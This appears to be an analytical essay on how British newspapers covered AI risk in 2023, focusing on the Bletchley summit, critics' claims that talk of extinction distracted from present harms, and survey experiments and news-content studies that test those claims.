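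The law professor Albert Sanchez-Graells, writing on the media law blog Inforrm, thought that claims of an existential threat had "jolted" Sunak into action. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) similarly describes a "state of panic" among policymakers after the extinction statement as the background to the June announcement. The press release of 7 June supports both accounts. But the government had named existential threats two weeks before that release, so the extinction statement can't have first put the subject on Sunak's agenda. The pause letter, Hogarth's essay and Hinton's resignation all came early enough to have done so.

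Clifford gave MPs a more technical version of this account a week after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected companies to invest 10 to 100 times as much in the models due in 2024. Nobody, including the developers, could predict what those models would be able to do. Clifford called the summer of 2023 "the calm before the storm" and did not mention the press. He was defending a recently finished project in which he had taken part, but his reasoning doesn't depend on anybody having panicked.

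Sunak may also have wanted to raise Britain's standing in the world, and his own. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, gave him credit for attempting global leadership. A cooler analysis in The Times, *Rishi Sunak’s three goals for AI summit*, accepted that he was immersed in the details of large language models and wanted the world to look at their risks, but judged that only one of the three goals had much to do with AI. The government's own words support this explanation best. The government boasted in its summit announcement that leaving the EU let Britain act faster, and in June Sunak said he wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

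That ambition alone can't explain the choice of subject, since Britain could have sought the same role with a summit on discrimination or jobs. The House of Lords committee had proposed a summit on the ethical use of AI in 2018, but the government then did not hold one. By June 2023 the heads of the leading laboratories were willing to come to London and talk about catastrophe, which The Times, the Mail and the i had just put on their front pages.

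## How did British outlets report the Bletchley summit?

Few British front pages covered the Bletchley summit, and those that did covered it largely because of Elon Musk. Journalists and commentators disagreed about whether it was a diplomatic success, a meeting arranged around technology companies, or two days of science fiction. Their views did not divide neatly between left and right. There seems to be no systematic study of the coverage, so the evidence consists of front pages, headlines and individual articles.

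### What happened on the two days

Ministers, officials, scientists and company heads met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. The Week's *When Rishi met Elon* mentioned guests including Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president; Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission; and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science.

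On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. Milligan and Deutsch had reported that Sunak was pressing other governments to accept such language. But the word "catastrophic" appears only once in the Declaration, and "existential" and "extinction" do not appear.

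In the Declaration, the governments discussed present harms before frontier AI. They noted that AI was already used in housing, employment and justice, and that it posed risks there too. They called bias, privacy, fairness and deceptive content "critically important". However, the agenda for joint work at the end of the Declaration is about frontier AI, so both supporters and critics of the summit could quote the text to support their views.

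The second day's main session was smaller and did not include China. Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies discussed how to test new models. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), records their agreement that tests should take place before and after a model's release and cover national security, public safety and harm to society. The governments said they "plan to" collaborate, and the statement does not oblige any company to hand over a model. The Week made the arrangement sound firmer, reporting that governments could now assess models from eight companies before release.

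Forrest (2023) reported in *Sunak clashes with Elon Musk*, an article for The Independent, that when reporters pressed Sunak on the lack of binding rules, he said regulation had to be "empirically based".

Musk attended the first day. ITV News' *Elon Musk warns world to 'prepare for the worst' on AI* (2023) reported that he told broadcasters "a little bit of fear" of AI was probably wise. On the second evening, Sunak interviewed him for about 40 minutes in front of business leaders at Lancaster House in London. Musk predicted that eventually nobody would need a job, and he wanted humanoid robots to have an off switch in case they turned against people. According to The Irish News (2023), nobody broadcast the event live or filmed it independently.

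### Before, during and after

Many of the surviving headlines come from *Data Policy Digest*, a newsletter from Connected by Data, a campaign group that wanted the public to have more say over AI. Others are in the references of an online encyclopedia entry, *AI Safety Summit 2023*. Connected by Data had helped to organise a protest against the summit and was looking out for coverage of it, so its list shows which stories existed but not how common each kind was.

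The table sorts nine pieces by news peg, by the person or group that came first in the headline or opening, and by framing. It relies heavily on headlines.

| When | Outlet | Peg | Who came first | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Financial Times | An open letter to Sunak, as an exclusive | Campaigners and trade unions | The summit leaves out people whom AI affects |
| Before | The Telegraph | A planned government chatbot | Rishi Sunak | AI will make tax and pensions easier |
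| Before | The Sun | The coming summit | Michelle Donelan, as the author | The risks are real but the benefits are worth having |
| During | The Guardian | The Declaration | The governments that signed it | "Catastrophic" danger |
| During | The Times | The opening of the summit | King Charles | Countries must work together |
| During | Daily Mail | The first day | Elon Musk | A "chilling" warning |
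| During | ITV News | The first day | Elon Musk | Prepare for the worst |
| After | BBC News | Sunak's interview with Musk | Elon Musk | The end of work |
| After | The Independent | Sunak's interview with Musk | Rishi Sunak and Elon Musk | An embarrassment for the Prime Minister |

Before the summit, British outlets reported on the guest list. On 23 October 2023, Byline Times complained in *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit* that the public had no way of finding out who was coming. The Independent observed in an analysis that almost all the discussion had been about who would attend or, more often, who would not. Joe Biden and most European leaders were staying away. The Times reported on civil servants who wanted to keep Israel out.

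Political journalists often report snubs, and can do so without knowing how an AI model works. Forrest, The Independent's political correspondent, wrote that Downing Street denied world leaders were snubbing the summit, and described the planned conversation with Musk as a "coup" for Sunak. The conversation had not yet happened, so the "coup" was that a celebrity had agreed to attend.

The government also supplied more cheerful material. The Telegraph's chatbot story and Donelan's article in The Sun both presented AI as something useful that the government was bringing to ordinary people. This is close to what the Reuters Institute found in 2018, except that the product in The Telegraph's headline was the government's own.

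The summit competed with other news for the front pages. On the morning it opened, at least seven national papers led on the Covid-19 inquiry, according to the Strathspey Herald's *What the papers say* (2023), a review of the day's front pages. On 2 November, several led on British citizens leaving Gaza. Of the eleven papers The Independent reviewed that day, only the Daily Mail led on the summit, with Musk's warning.

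By 3 November, The Guardian, The Times and The Telegraph had the summit on their front pages, three of the twelve papers listed in the Inverness Courier's *What the papers say* (2023). The Daily Star led on the rescue of "Britain's loneliest sheep". In May it had chosen a story about a beluga whale over the extinction statement.

Three of twelve papers had also led on the extinction statement, when the only news was one sentence and its signatories. The comparison is a little unfair to the summit, which took place less than a month into the war in Gaza. Still, a meeting of 28 countries did not obviously make AI risk a bigger front-page story than it had been in the spring. The most alarming front page of the period appeared before the summit. On 27 October, Metro reported Sunak's speech at the Royal Society under the headline "End of the world is A.I.", according to *What the papers say*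 (2023), a review of front pages in the Laois Nationalist, an Irish local paper.

Online and broadcast coverage was probably much heavier than the front pages suggest, and editors there emphasised different parts of the same events. The UK government's (2023) press release on the Declaration announced a "world-first agreement" on the "opportunities and risks posed by frontier AI". The Guardian's headline highlighted the Declaration's single use of "catastrophic". The Times focused on the King's recorded message about the need for countries to co-operate. All three descriptions were accurate, but each would have given a reader a quite different idea of what had been agreed.

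Although the summit was about catastrophic risk, several large outlets led their reports of Musk's interview with jobs, the subject that had worried Sarah O'Connor's readers in 2017. The BBC's headline was "Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will put an end to work", and ITV News' *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will bring a time* (2023) also opened with the prospect that paid work would become redundant. Musk talked about dangerous robots too, and The Independent included them in its second headline.

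### A diplomatic success

Supporters of the summit mostly praised the diplomacy. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Politico that getting China and the United States to sign the same statement on frontier AI risks was "a major achievement in itself". The Week quoted this under a heading that called the summit a "diplomatic coup". It also quoted The Guardian's view that France's offer to host a later summit guaranteed that Sunak's initiative would continue.

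The summit's success was more visible in Whitehall than outside it. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, the Institute for Government, which had called the summit a bold gamble, judged it "a brief success" that voters were unlikely to notice much. It also suggested that Sunak was thinking about his legacy and perhaps his future, since some people thought he might look for a job in Silicon Valley.

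Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, thought British commentators were too ready to sneer. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argued that the British state had lost so much credibility that any ministerial announcement now provoked "a torrent of cynicism". He suggested that people would have celebrated the same event if Tony Blair had held it in 1998. He has a point, although Blair's government, unlike the one that hosted Bletchley, had not changed prime ministers more than once in the previous year and a half.

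The diplomatic frame is an obviously weak way to report on AI because it measures success by who came and who signed, and a government can do well on both counts without making any model safer. Labour made roughly this complaint. Peter Kyle, the shadow science secretary, said it was not good enough for Sunak to refuse to rush after warning the public of risks that "could end our way of life". Labour accepted the warnings and asked why the government was doing so little about the danger.

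### The open letter

More than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in a letter on 30 October that the summit was a "missed opportunity". Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group organised the letter, and the signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and trade union federations from several countries. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) includes the letter's main passages.

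The signatories objected that the summit was a "closed door event" that marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also thought the government was too interested in "remote" existential risks from systems built by companies that now wanted to help write the rules. They wrote that people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm, or being refused fair treatment for a loan because of their postcode.

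A reader could accept either objection without the other, since a summit on extinction could have invited trade unions and a summit on unfair lending could have been full of banks. Combining them made a stronger story, in which the companies had chosen to focus on a distant danger because it suited them.

The letter's organisers kept a list of its coverage, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), with 49 entries, including the BBC's six o'clock and ten o'clock television news, Sky News, the Financial Times and the Daily Mail. The Mail reported critics' fears that big technology companies would be left to grade their own homework, a phrase Sunak had used about the companies a few days earlier.

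The list slightly overstates the letter's press coverage, because it includes a letter to the editor of the Financial Times and several foreign websites that seem to have run the same news agency story. All three Guardian links lead to its opinion section. The Daily Mail is the only right-leaning national daily on the list, which has no entries for The Times, The Telegraph, The Sun or the Daily Express. The campaigners may have missed some articles, but they had good reason to look for them. About 4,600 people visited the letter's website.

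Some outlets also used the campaigners' press release in the way that Brennen had criticised in technology reporting. The left-wing daily the Morning Star published its story under the release's own headline, *AI summit is dominated by Big Tech and a 'missed opportunity'*. Campaigners, like companies, can give a reporter a nearly finished story, and these campaigners had provided a news peg two days before the summit, short quotations and a list of people to ring.

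Sky News reported the letter together with the arrival of celebrities, under a headline about Musk and "ChatGPT boss" Sam Altman jetting in while Sunak received warnings of threats in the "here and now". One of the bosses helped to publicise the campaigners' complaint about the attention paid to technology bosses.

The headlines were also blunter than the letter. The phrase "dominated by Big Tech" came from the press release, while the letter described the involvement of civil society as "selective and limited". The letter's wording was more accurate, since some campaigners and independent researchers did attend and issued a joint statement afterwards. The complaint about company influence had public support, though. In a Savanta poll reported by PoliticsHome, 55% of people thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. In the same poll, 76% thought it important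 for Britain to host the summit, so many people must have held both opinions.

### Science fiction, from the left and the right

The charge that the summit was a distraction came from both ends of the political range, for different reasons.

Left-leaning writers were suspicious about who benefited. Before the summit, The Guardian ran the headline "How the UK's emphasis on apocalyptic AI risk helps business". In the paper's comment pages, the technology journalist Chris Stokel-Walker saw a benefit to Sunak too. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, he described the summit as the passion project of a prime minister desperate for good news and heading for a crushing election defeat. The Observer, then The Guardian's Sunday sister paper, told Sunak that the problem was not AI but the corporations that controlled it.

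On the right, a writer for ConservativeHome, a website read by Conservative party members, called the focus on existential risk "a waste of time". The writer argued that the summit had dropped real concerns for "sci-fi narratives about the impending AI apocalypse" and that the question of extinction should be left to philosophers. The trade unions shared some of those real concerns, including unemployment, inequality and stress at work. But the writer favoured the government's light, decentralised approach to regulation, the opposite of what most of the letter's signatories wanted, and thought Sunak had wasted a chance to promote it to the world.

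The ConservativeHome article objects to frontier AI as a subject, but biological weapons, one of the risks it says the government should take seriously, are a danger from frontier models. It cites a prediction by the head of Anthropic that AI could help to develop such weapons within two years. Misuse of this kind was one of the summit's main topics and one of the chief reasons for discussing frontier AI.

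Others saw the summit as a remedy for speculation about AI. In an analysis, The Independent complained that too much of the conversation since ChatGPT had resembled "speculative fiction", and hoped the summit would make it more scientific. Afterwards, the Financial Times ran an editorial headlined "In AI, focus on technocrats not terminators". Connected by Data, a critic of the summit, read the editorial as welcoming a move towards the mundane.

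The official record gives this second view some support. Michael Frank's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the American think tank CSIS, divides the discussions into four kinds of risk: misuse, unexpected capabilities, loss of control, and AI's spread through society, which covered bias and job losses. Frank quotes the summit's conclusion that current systems were "relatively easily controlled" and "do not present an existential risk". No outlet seems to have put that in a headline. Nor did it help that Donelan, a minister, told reporters on the second day that a Terminator-style scenario was a "potential area" where AI might lead.

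According to Fortune (2023), the Financial Times found that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement on AI's "existential risk to humanity" and wanted stricter measures than the Declaration contained. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that such statements would lead to regulation that favoured a few big firms. This report fits badly with the idea that talk of extinction mainly served American companies, because the academics were citing existential risk to ask for tougher rules and a scientist at one of those companies was arguing against them. One week's headlines are not enough to tell whether the subject pushed other harms out of the news.

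### "Is that not existential for him?"

Kamala Harris gave the critics a quotable line in a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. She described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

In the usual sense of existential risk, the answer to Harris's question is no, since only one man is in danger. Harris used the word in its everyday sense, in which something is existential if a person's own life depends on it. She took a word that made present harms sound small and applied it to one of them. This was clever, but it also made the word less useful, because a reader who meets both senses in the same week may no longer know which danger a minister means.

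Campaigners had been saying much the same for months, but Harris was vice president of the United States. Bennett argued that journalists index the news to mainstream politics. If so, Harris had widened the range of views they were likely to report. Politico ran the headline "Existential to who?" and noted that the speech echoed civil society groups. Before the speech, a British official had told Politico that it would show the summit to be a "real focal point" for global regulation, but Politico thought the speech might slightly overshadow Bletchley.

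The disagreement between London and Washington was partly one of emphasis. The United States signed the Declaration, including the sentence about catastrophic harm, on the same day as Harris's speech. A reporter could still easily have presented the speech as a split between the two governments. The front-page reviews for 2 and 3 November do not mention Harris.

### The Prime Minister as interviewer

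British journalists disliked Sunak's interview with Elon Musk more than anything else about the summit, and they covered it heavily. The Guardian compared Sunak to an "eager chatshow host". Sam Coates, deputy political editor of Sky News, called the interview "one of the maddest events I've ever covered" and complained of 40 minutes of soft questions. In The Times, Matt Chorley asked why the Prime Minister was behaving like Gloria Hunniford, a veteran television presenter, and hanging on Musk's every word. Before the interview took place, PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"* quoted experts who called the plan for it "undemocratic" and "depressing".

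These sketches were about Sunak, and AI was almost incidental. The joke was that he had swapped roles with the press. Normally a journalist interviews a powerful person and a minister decides how to respond. Here the minister asked the questions, politely, so nobody in the room tested whether Musk's predictions were any good.

Musk's position was awkward because xAI, an AI developer he had launched that summer, was one of the ten companies in the testing discussion and so might itself be tested. Most of the mockery left this out. Forrest's article describes him as a billionaire, a tech mogul and the boss of X and Tesla, but does not mention xAI. Musk himself seemed more alert to mixed motives. Shortly before the interview, he shared a cartoon in which world leaders called AI a catastrophic risk while each privately hoped to develop it first.

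Reports often quoted company figures for reassurance as well as alarm. LBC's *Elon Musk says AI is 'one of the biggest threats to humanity'* balanced Musk with Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who worked for Meta. Clegg thought fears about the end of civilisation were overblown and was more worried about faked material in elections. The two men disagreed, but both had a large stake in how governments regulated AI.

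### Three articles, coded as in 2018

Coding three reports on the summit for news pegs and sources, the method Reuters Institute researchers used in 2018, illustrates what might be difficult in a proper study. The reports were chosen because they differ, so they don't show how common each type was.

| Article | Peg | Lead source |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Star, 31 October | The open letter (civil society) | The signatories (civil society) |
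| ITV News, 1 November | The summit's first day (government) | Elon Musk (industry) |
| Forrest in The Independent, 3 November | Sunak's interview with Musk (government, or possibly industry) | Elon Musk (industry) |

The Morning Star article is the simplest to classify. In the other two, the news peg was a government event but the lead source was an industry figure. A study that looked only at pegs might conclude that the industry-led pattern of 2018 had broken down by the time of the summit, while one that looked at lead sources might conclude from the same two articles that it had continued.

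Counting every source does not remove the difficulty. Forrest quotes five people: Musk, Sunak, Donelan, and the Labour politicians Jonathan Ashworth and Peter Kyle. Industry therefore provides one source in five, well below the 33% of 2018, and the government provides two. But the article quotes Musk at far greater length than Donelan, Ashworth or Kyle, and puts his prediction about work in the headline. Four of the five are politicians, as one would expect from a political correspondent, and none is a scientist or campaigner. A coder would also have to decide whether to group the two Labour politicians with the government or separately.

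A proper count would take every article about the summit from a fixed set of outlets, say from 23 October to 10 November, and have two people code them separately. They would first need a rule for classifying stories about a company boss at a government event. Musk was in so many stories that this rule could decide whether the coverage looked led by industry or by the state.

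## Did existential risk crowd out other harms and other voices?

Critics of the 2023 coverage often complained that talk of extinction distracted from present harms. Another claim is that technology companies no longer dominated AI news as they had in 2018. The two claims need separate tests because a newspaper could report discrimination thoroughly and still quote only chief executives.

The evidence on present harms is better. Readers in an experiment still worried about these harms after seeing headlines about extinction, and British news sites published plenty of stories about fraud, jobs and discrimination. Nobody has shown whether the sites would have published more of these without the extinction stories. There are good examples involving the companies, but apparently no count.

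### The case for distraction

According to Nielsen, Nirit Weiss-Blatt criticises an "AI panic" in which journalists emphasise possible extinction and so divert attention from discrimination, inequality, and the energy and water that AI consumes. The argument depends on attention being limited. A newspaper has one front page a day, and a reporter who spends the afternoon ringing the signatories of a statement can't spend it looking into a council's benefits software.

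Extinction attracts attention for reasons that have little to do with how likely it is. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, which draws on interviews from before ChatGPT, an arts and humanities scholar says that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tell "wonderful stories" about superintelligence. The scholar adds that this makes the danger easy to talk about but doesn't make it the greatest risk.

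Present harms are often harder to report. Someone refused a bank loan may never learn that software made the decision, and a journalist may need months and a leaked document to prove it. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, credit investigative journalists with helping to expose the Dutch child benefits scandal and problems with COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. If editors moved reporters from such investigations to coverage of extinction risk, the public would lose evidence of harm as well as discussion of it.

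In 2023 the editors of the science journal Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial to dispute it, and its title hints at the usual reply, that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. That reply is reasonable and justifies paying some attention to extinction, but it doesn't settle how much.

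*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and Meta's Nick Clegg among the people who have made the distraction argument. Gebru is a prominent critic of the technology companies and Clegg was speaking for one of them, so the argument doesn't simply divide the industry from its critics.

### The Lords want a "rebalance"

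The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee backed this argument on 2 February 2024 in *Large language models and generative AI*. The peers thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers. According to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*, they wanted ministers to address more pressing problems, such as how easily people can produce disinformation with language models. They also supported mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, so they did not dismiss the dangers of advanced AI altogether.

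But the committee and the AI ethics researchers wanted different things. According to *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), a summary from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the peers' main complaint was that the government had too narrow a view of AI safety. They asked it to "rebalance" towards opportunities while tackling nearer risks. A minister who took this advice might shift attention from extinction to economic growth instead of biased software, whereas the distraction argument tends to assume that the attention would go to present harms.

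Reports on the committee's work show how easily that could happen. UKAuthority's headline, *Lords urge government to be less cautious about AI*, does not reflect the concerns of a campaigner against unfair algorithms. The article describes the "real and growing" risk identified by the committee as regulations stifling the market, whereas SCL describes it as regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules that govern them. Rules written to suit big companies can stifle small ones, but UKAuthority's readers could have concluded that the peers were mainly worried about too much regulation.

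The committee could cite public spending as well as headlines. UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (2024), a summary of the inquiry, put government funding for the AI Safety Institute at £400 million to the end of the decade. To show that this came at the expense of work on present harms, we would need to know how the Treasury would otherwise have used the money. It might have gone to a regulator investigating discrimination, or to something unrelated to AI.

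### Does one worry push out another?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and the hype then distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase the hype, companies still have reason to care about immediate harms, because these damage their brands.

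AI headlines increased about fivefold between January and May 2023, so stories about extinction and stories about discrimination could both have become more common. The extra coverage may instead have displaced stories unrelated to AI. Front-page space was limited on any single morning, though, because only one story can lead the page.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about existential risk distracts readers from immediate harms. In three online experiments in February, May and June 2024, they showed some of their 10,800 participants five headlines about existential risk, each with the article's opening lines. Other participants saw five about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or five about the benefits of AI, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in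 the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how significant their impact would be. If the distraction argument is right about readers, those who had just read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower. The table shows how the ratings differed.

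| Rating of immediate harms | Participants | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (February) | American | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (June) | American | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (June) | American | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (May) | British and American | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (June) | American | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
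| Impact (May) | British and American | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (June) | American | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small P-value means chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. The adjustment makes the test stricter, because people who run many tests will find some differences by chance. Only the first result passes this stricter test, and it is evidence against the distraction argument, since readers of the extinction headlines thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm.

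The one negative result only just misses the cut-off, and it comes from the only experiment that included Britons, who made up 1,500 of its 3,000 participants. This does not show that British readers are easier to distract, because the published result combines them with the Americans. The June experiment, which had only American participants, did not repeat the result, but it was also larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one from each category. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so somebody could analyse the British half separately.

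If the fall in May was real, it may have been a contrast effect. After reading about the end of humanity, a person might rate the impact of a biased recruitment tool six out of ten instead of seven, without caring any less about the people it rejects.

The article's title is stronger than its results justify. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write that they did not find "consistent evidence" of distraction. This is a better description, because failing to detect an effect doesn't prove that there is none. Hoes was similarly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

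Still, the experiments are evidence against the idea that readers can worry about only one kind of AI risk at a time. In the June experiment, participants rated existential risks well below immediate ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had seen. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential risks include human extinction. Perhaps some participants gave extinction a lower impact rating because they didn't believe it would happen.

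### What editors leave out

The experiments can't show what newspapers would have printed without the extinction story. Participants shown the extinction headlines had already seen years of news about biased software, fake videos and job losses, and could draw on it when answering. If editors had neglected such stories for a year, readers would have known of fewer harms, and an experiment lasting a few minutes would not detect that effect.

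The experiment also differed from ordinary news reading. Participants read five headlines once, written in the style of a sober American broadsheet, and answered questions in the same survey. A MailOnline reader in 2023 could see warnings for months, in a much more sensational style and alongside other news.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes a similar distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against a simple version of the claim that existential risk distracts individuals from other harms, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. On that view, the damage happens when officials decide which problems to study, and it could happen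 even if every voter remained worried about discrimination.

Hoes and Gilardi also relied on a doubtful account of news coverage. They cite Roe and Perkins for the claim that alarmist coverage often aligns with existential risk themes, but the "impending danger" headlines in that study included warnings about jobs, which Hoes and Gilardi count as an immediate harm.

### The harms in British news

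Allaham and his colleagues collected news articles published in six countries from January 2022 to October 2024 and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, pick out those that described an effect of AI. The model then summarised each harmful effect and assigned it to one of seven categories. For 300 harms, its choices matched the researchers' own well, with an average score of 0.90 out of 1.

The study found 2,114 British articles that reported at least one harm. An article could report several, so the shares reporting each harm add up to more than 100%.

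| Kind of harm | British articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud, disinformation and weapons | 804 | 38% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm, such as job loss | 779 | 37% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 449 | 21% |
| Safety, failures and limitations of AI systems | 400 | 19% |
| Misinformation | 390 | 18% |
| Privacy and security | 326 | 15% |
| Over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency | 230 | 11% |

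Present harms clearly did not disappear from British news. Stories about discrimination and toxic content alone outnumbered those in the entire category that includes AI systems escaping human control. That category also covers unreliable chatbots and software whose decisions nobody can explain, so loss of control must account for less than 19%, perhaps much less. The 19% isn't an upper limit for every kind of catastrophe, because the researchers put weapons and mass harm under malicious use.

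These results cover some newspapers much better than others. The Guardian supplied 38% of the British articles, and The Guardian, The Telegraph, The Independent and The Times together supplied 72%. Across the six countries, the researchers could download fewer than a fifth of the articles they found, partly because of paywalls. The Guardian has no paywall, and in 2018 it was the exception to the industry-led pattern, so its large share of the sample probably makes British news look more attentive to discrimination than it was.

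The search terms also contributed to this result. They included "facial recognition", "predictive policing" and "deepfake", which lead to stories about discrimination and fraud, but not "extinction" or "superintelligence". Some came from a database of incidents in which AI had gone wrong, which was a sensible way to find harms but probably tilted the sample towards those that had already happened.

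*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, gave existential risk a separate category and found it in 7.24% of 16,312 articles from 27 countries. The European figure was 9.0%, which is only a rough guide to Britain. GPT-4o was less accurate at this finer sorting, and put about 15% of the harms in a test sample into a plainly wrong category. The study covers the same period and uses the same source of articles as the six-country study, so the two can't count as independent evidence.

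One result does support part of Weiss-Blatt's complaint. Environmental risks appeared in only 1.86% of the articles, about a quarter as many as existential risks. But more than half of the articles dealt with societal risks such as job losses and political deception, so coverage of other present harms may also have crowded out the environment.

Wang and co-authors reached a compatible result with a different method in *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* (2025). They compared British, American, Chinese and Indian newspapers, using Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's scheme for sorting stories about AI into utopian hopes and dystopian fears. British and American papers were more dystopian and focused on job losses and misinformation, while Chinese and Indian papers put more emphasis on growth, social progress and technological leadership.

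British coverage of generative AI could be gloomy without being mainly about extinction. Notes on the research describe a different omission, with coverage favouring stories of salvation or ruin through technology over structural accounts of who decides how to use it.

Neither team measured crowding out. Allaham and his colleagues combined 34 months of British articles into one set of figures, so we can't tell from them whether stories about discrimination fell during the spring of 2023 or around the Bletchley summit. A test would need to count those stories month by month in the same newspapers, starting well before ChatGPT. It would also need to measure how much original reporting they contained, because a count alone gives a rewritten press release about bias the same weight as an investigation.

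### Company heads as sources of alarm

In 2018 a third of the sources in British AI coverage came from industry, and most of these were senior figures describing what their technology could do. By 2023 reporters were still turning to senior industry figures, who now gave some of the best-known warnings about AI's dangers. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement that was the lead story in three national papers, and Elon Musk's comments made the headlines from the Bletchley summit.

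Rachel Coldicutt, a British technology researcher, argued that dramatic talk of "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, increases the influence of technology leaders and draws attention from current harms. Her article, summarised in the University of Glasgow's *AI narratives* (2024), looked back on the "Great AI Safety Hype Roadshow" of 2023. According to UKAuthority, Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, also said that exaggerated predictions of an apocalypse came from some of the technology firms.

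A frightening warning could benefit a company because it implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful and that ministers should consult the people who understand it. But it also gives ministers a reason to regulate the product, which an ordinary advertisement does not. And many of the people giving warnings, such as Stuart Russell, were academics.

No British study seems to have counted how often company heads were the source of warnings about AI's dangers, or what share of all sources they made up. Their share could have fallen even as their warnings became more prominent. If, hypothetically, 33 of 100 sources came from industry before the boom and 100 of 500 did afterwards, readers would encounter about three times as many industry sources while industry's share fell from 33% to 20%. AI coverage did grow fast enough for something like this to happen. *Framing Generative AI* (2026)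 examines whom elite American news outlets quoted and whom they held responsible for ethical problems. A similar study of British coverage would help.

In 2024 Nielsen thought that coverage still tended to be led by industry sources and often took claims about AI at face value. He largely agreed with a remark by Gebru, who had accused news organisations of hyping AI in every boom without checking what they had printed decades earlier. Nielsen had worked on the 2018 research, so his judgement was informed, but his only British evidence from after ChatGPT was the study of headlines, which he thought was perhaps closer to Weiss-Blatt's concerns. He was therefore applying an older finding to newer coverage, and nobody had yet checked whether it still held.

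Researchers who studied foreign newspapers were less critical of journalists. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. The researchers found less hype than critics had assumed, and plenty of conflict among governments, companies, experts and citizens. But all three papers tended to treat the spread of AI as inevitable, which João Magalhães, one of the researchers, thought had served Big Tech's interests.

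This influence is subtler than supplying a third of the quotations. A newspaper might quote a minister, a professor and a trade unionist, but nobody from a company, on how Britain should adapt to AI, without asking whether a hospital or school needs the product. Counting sources would make the article look independent of industry. The sample included no British papers, so whether they did this often remains an open question.

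Judging by the British examples, companies probably lost some control over the story in 2023, because governments and campaigners also made news and reporters asked awkward questions about regulation. But the companies seem to have remained prominent. Meta's Nick Clegg and Yann LeCun played down the risk of extinction while the heads of rival firms warned of it, so a reporter could present both sides of the argument by quoting only people in the industry.

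### Why the figures don't make a trend

The British figures don't show a trend over time because they measure different things. In 2018, nearly 60% of news articles had an industry peg. In early 2023, warnings of danger made up 37% of headlines. Between 2022 and 2024, malicious use featured in 38% of the articles that reported a harm.

| Research | Period | How the articles were found | What the researchers counted |
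|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | January to August 2018 | Four phrases associated with AI | Pegs and sources in six outlets |
| Roe and Perkins | January to May 2023 | AI terms in the headline | Themes of headlines |
| Horváthová | November 2022 to May 2023 | AI terms plus words such as "extinction" | Articles touching on existential risk |
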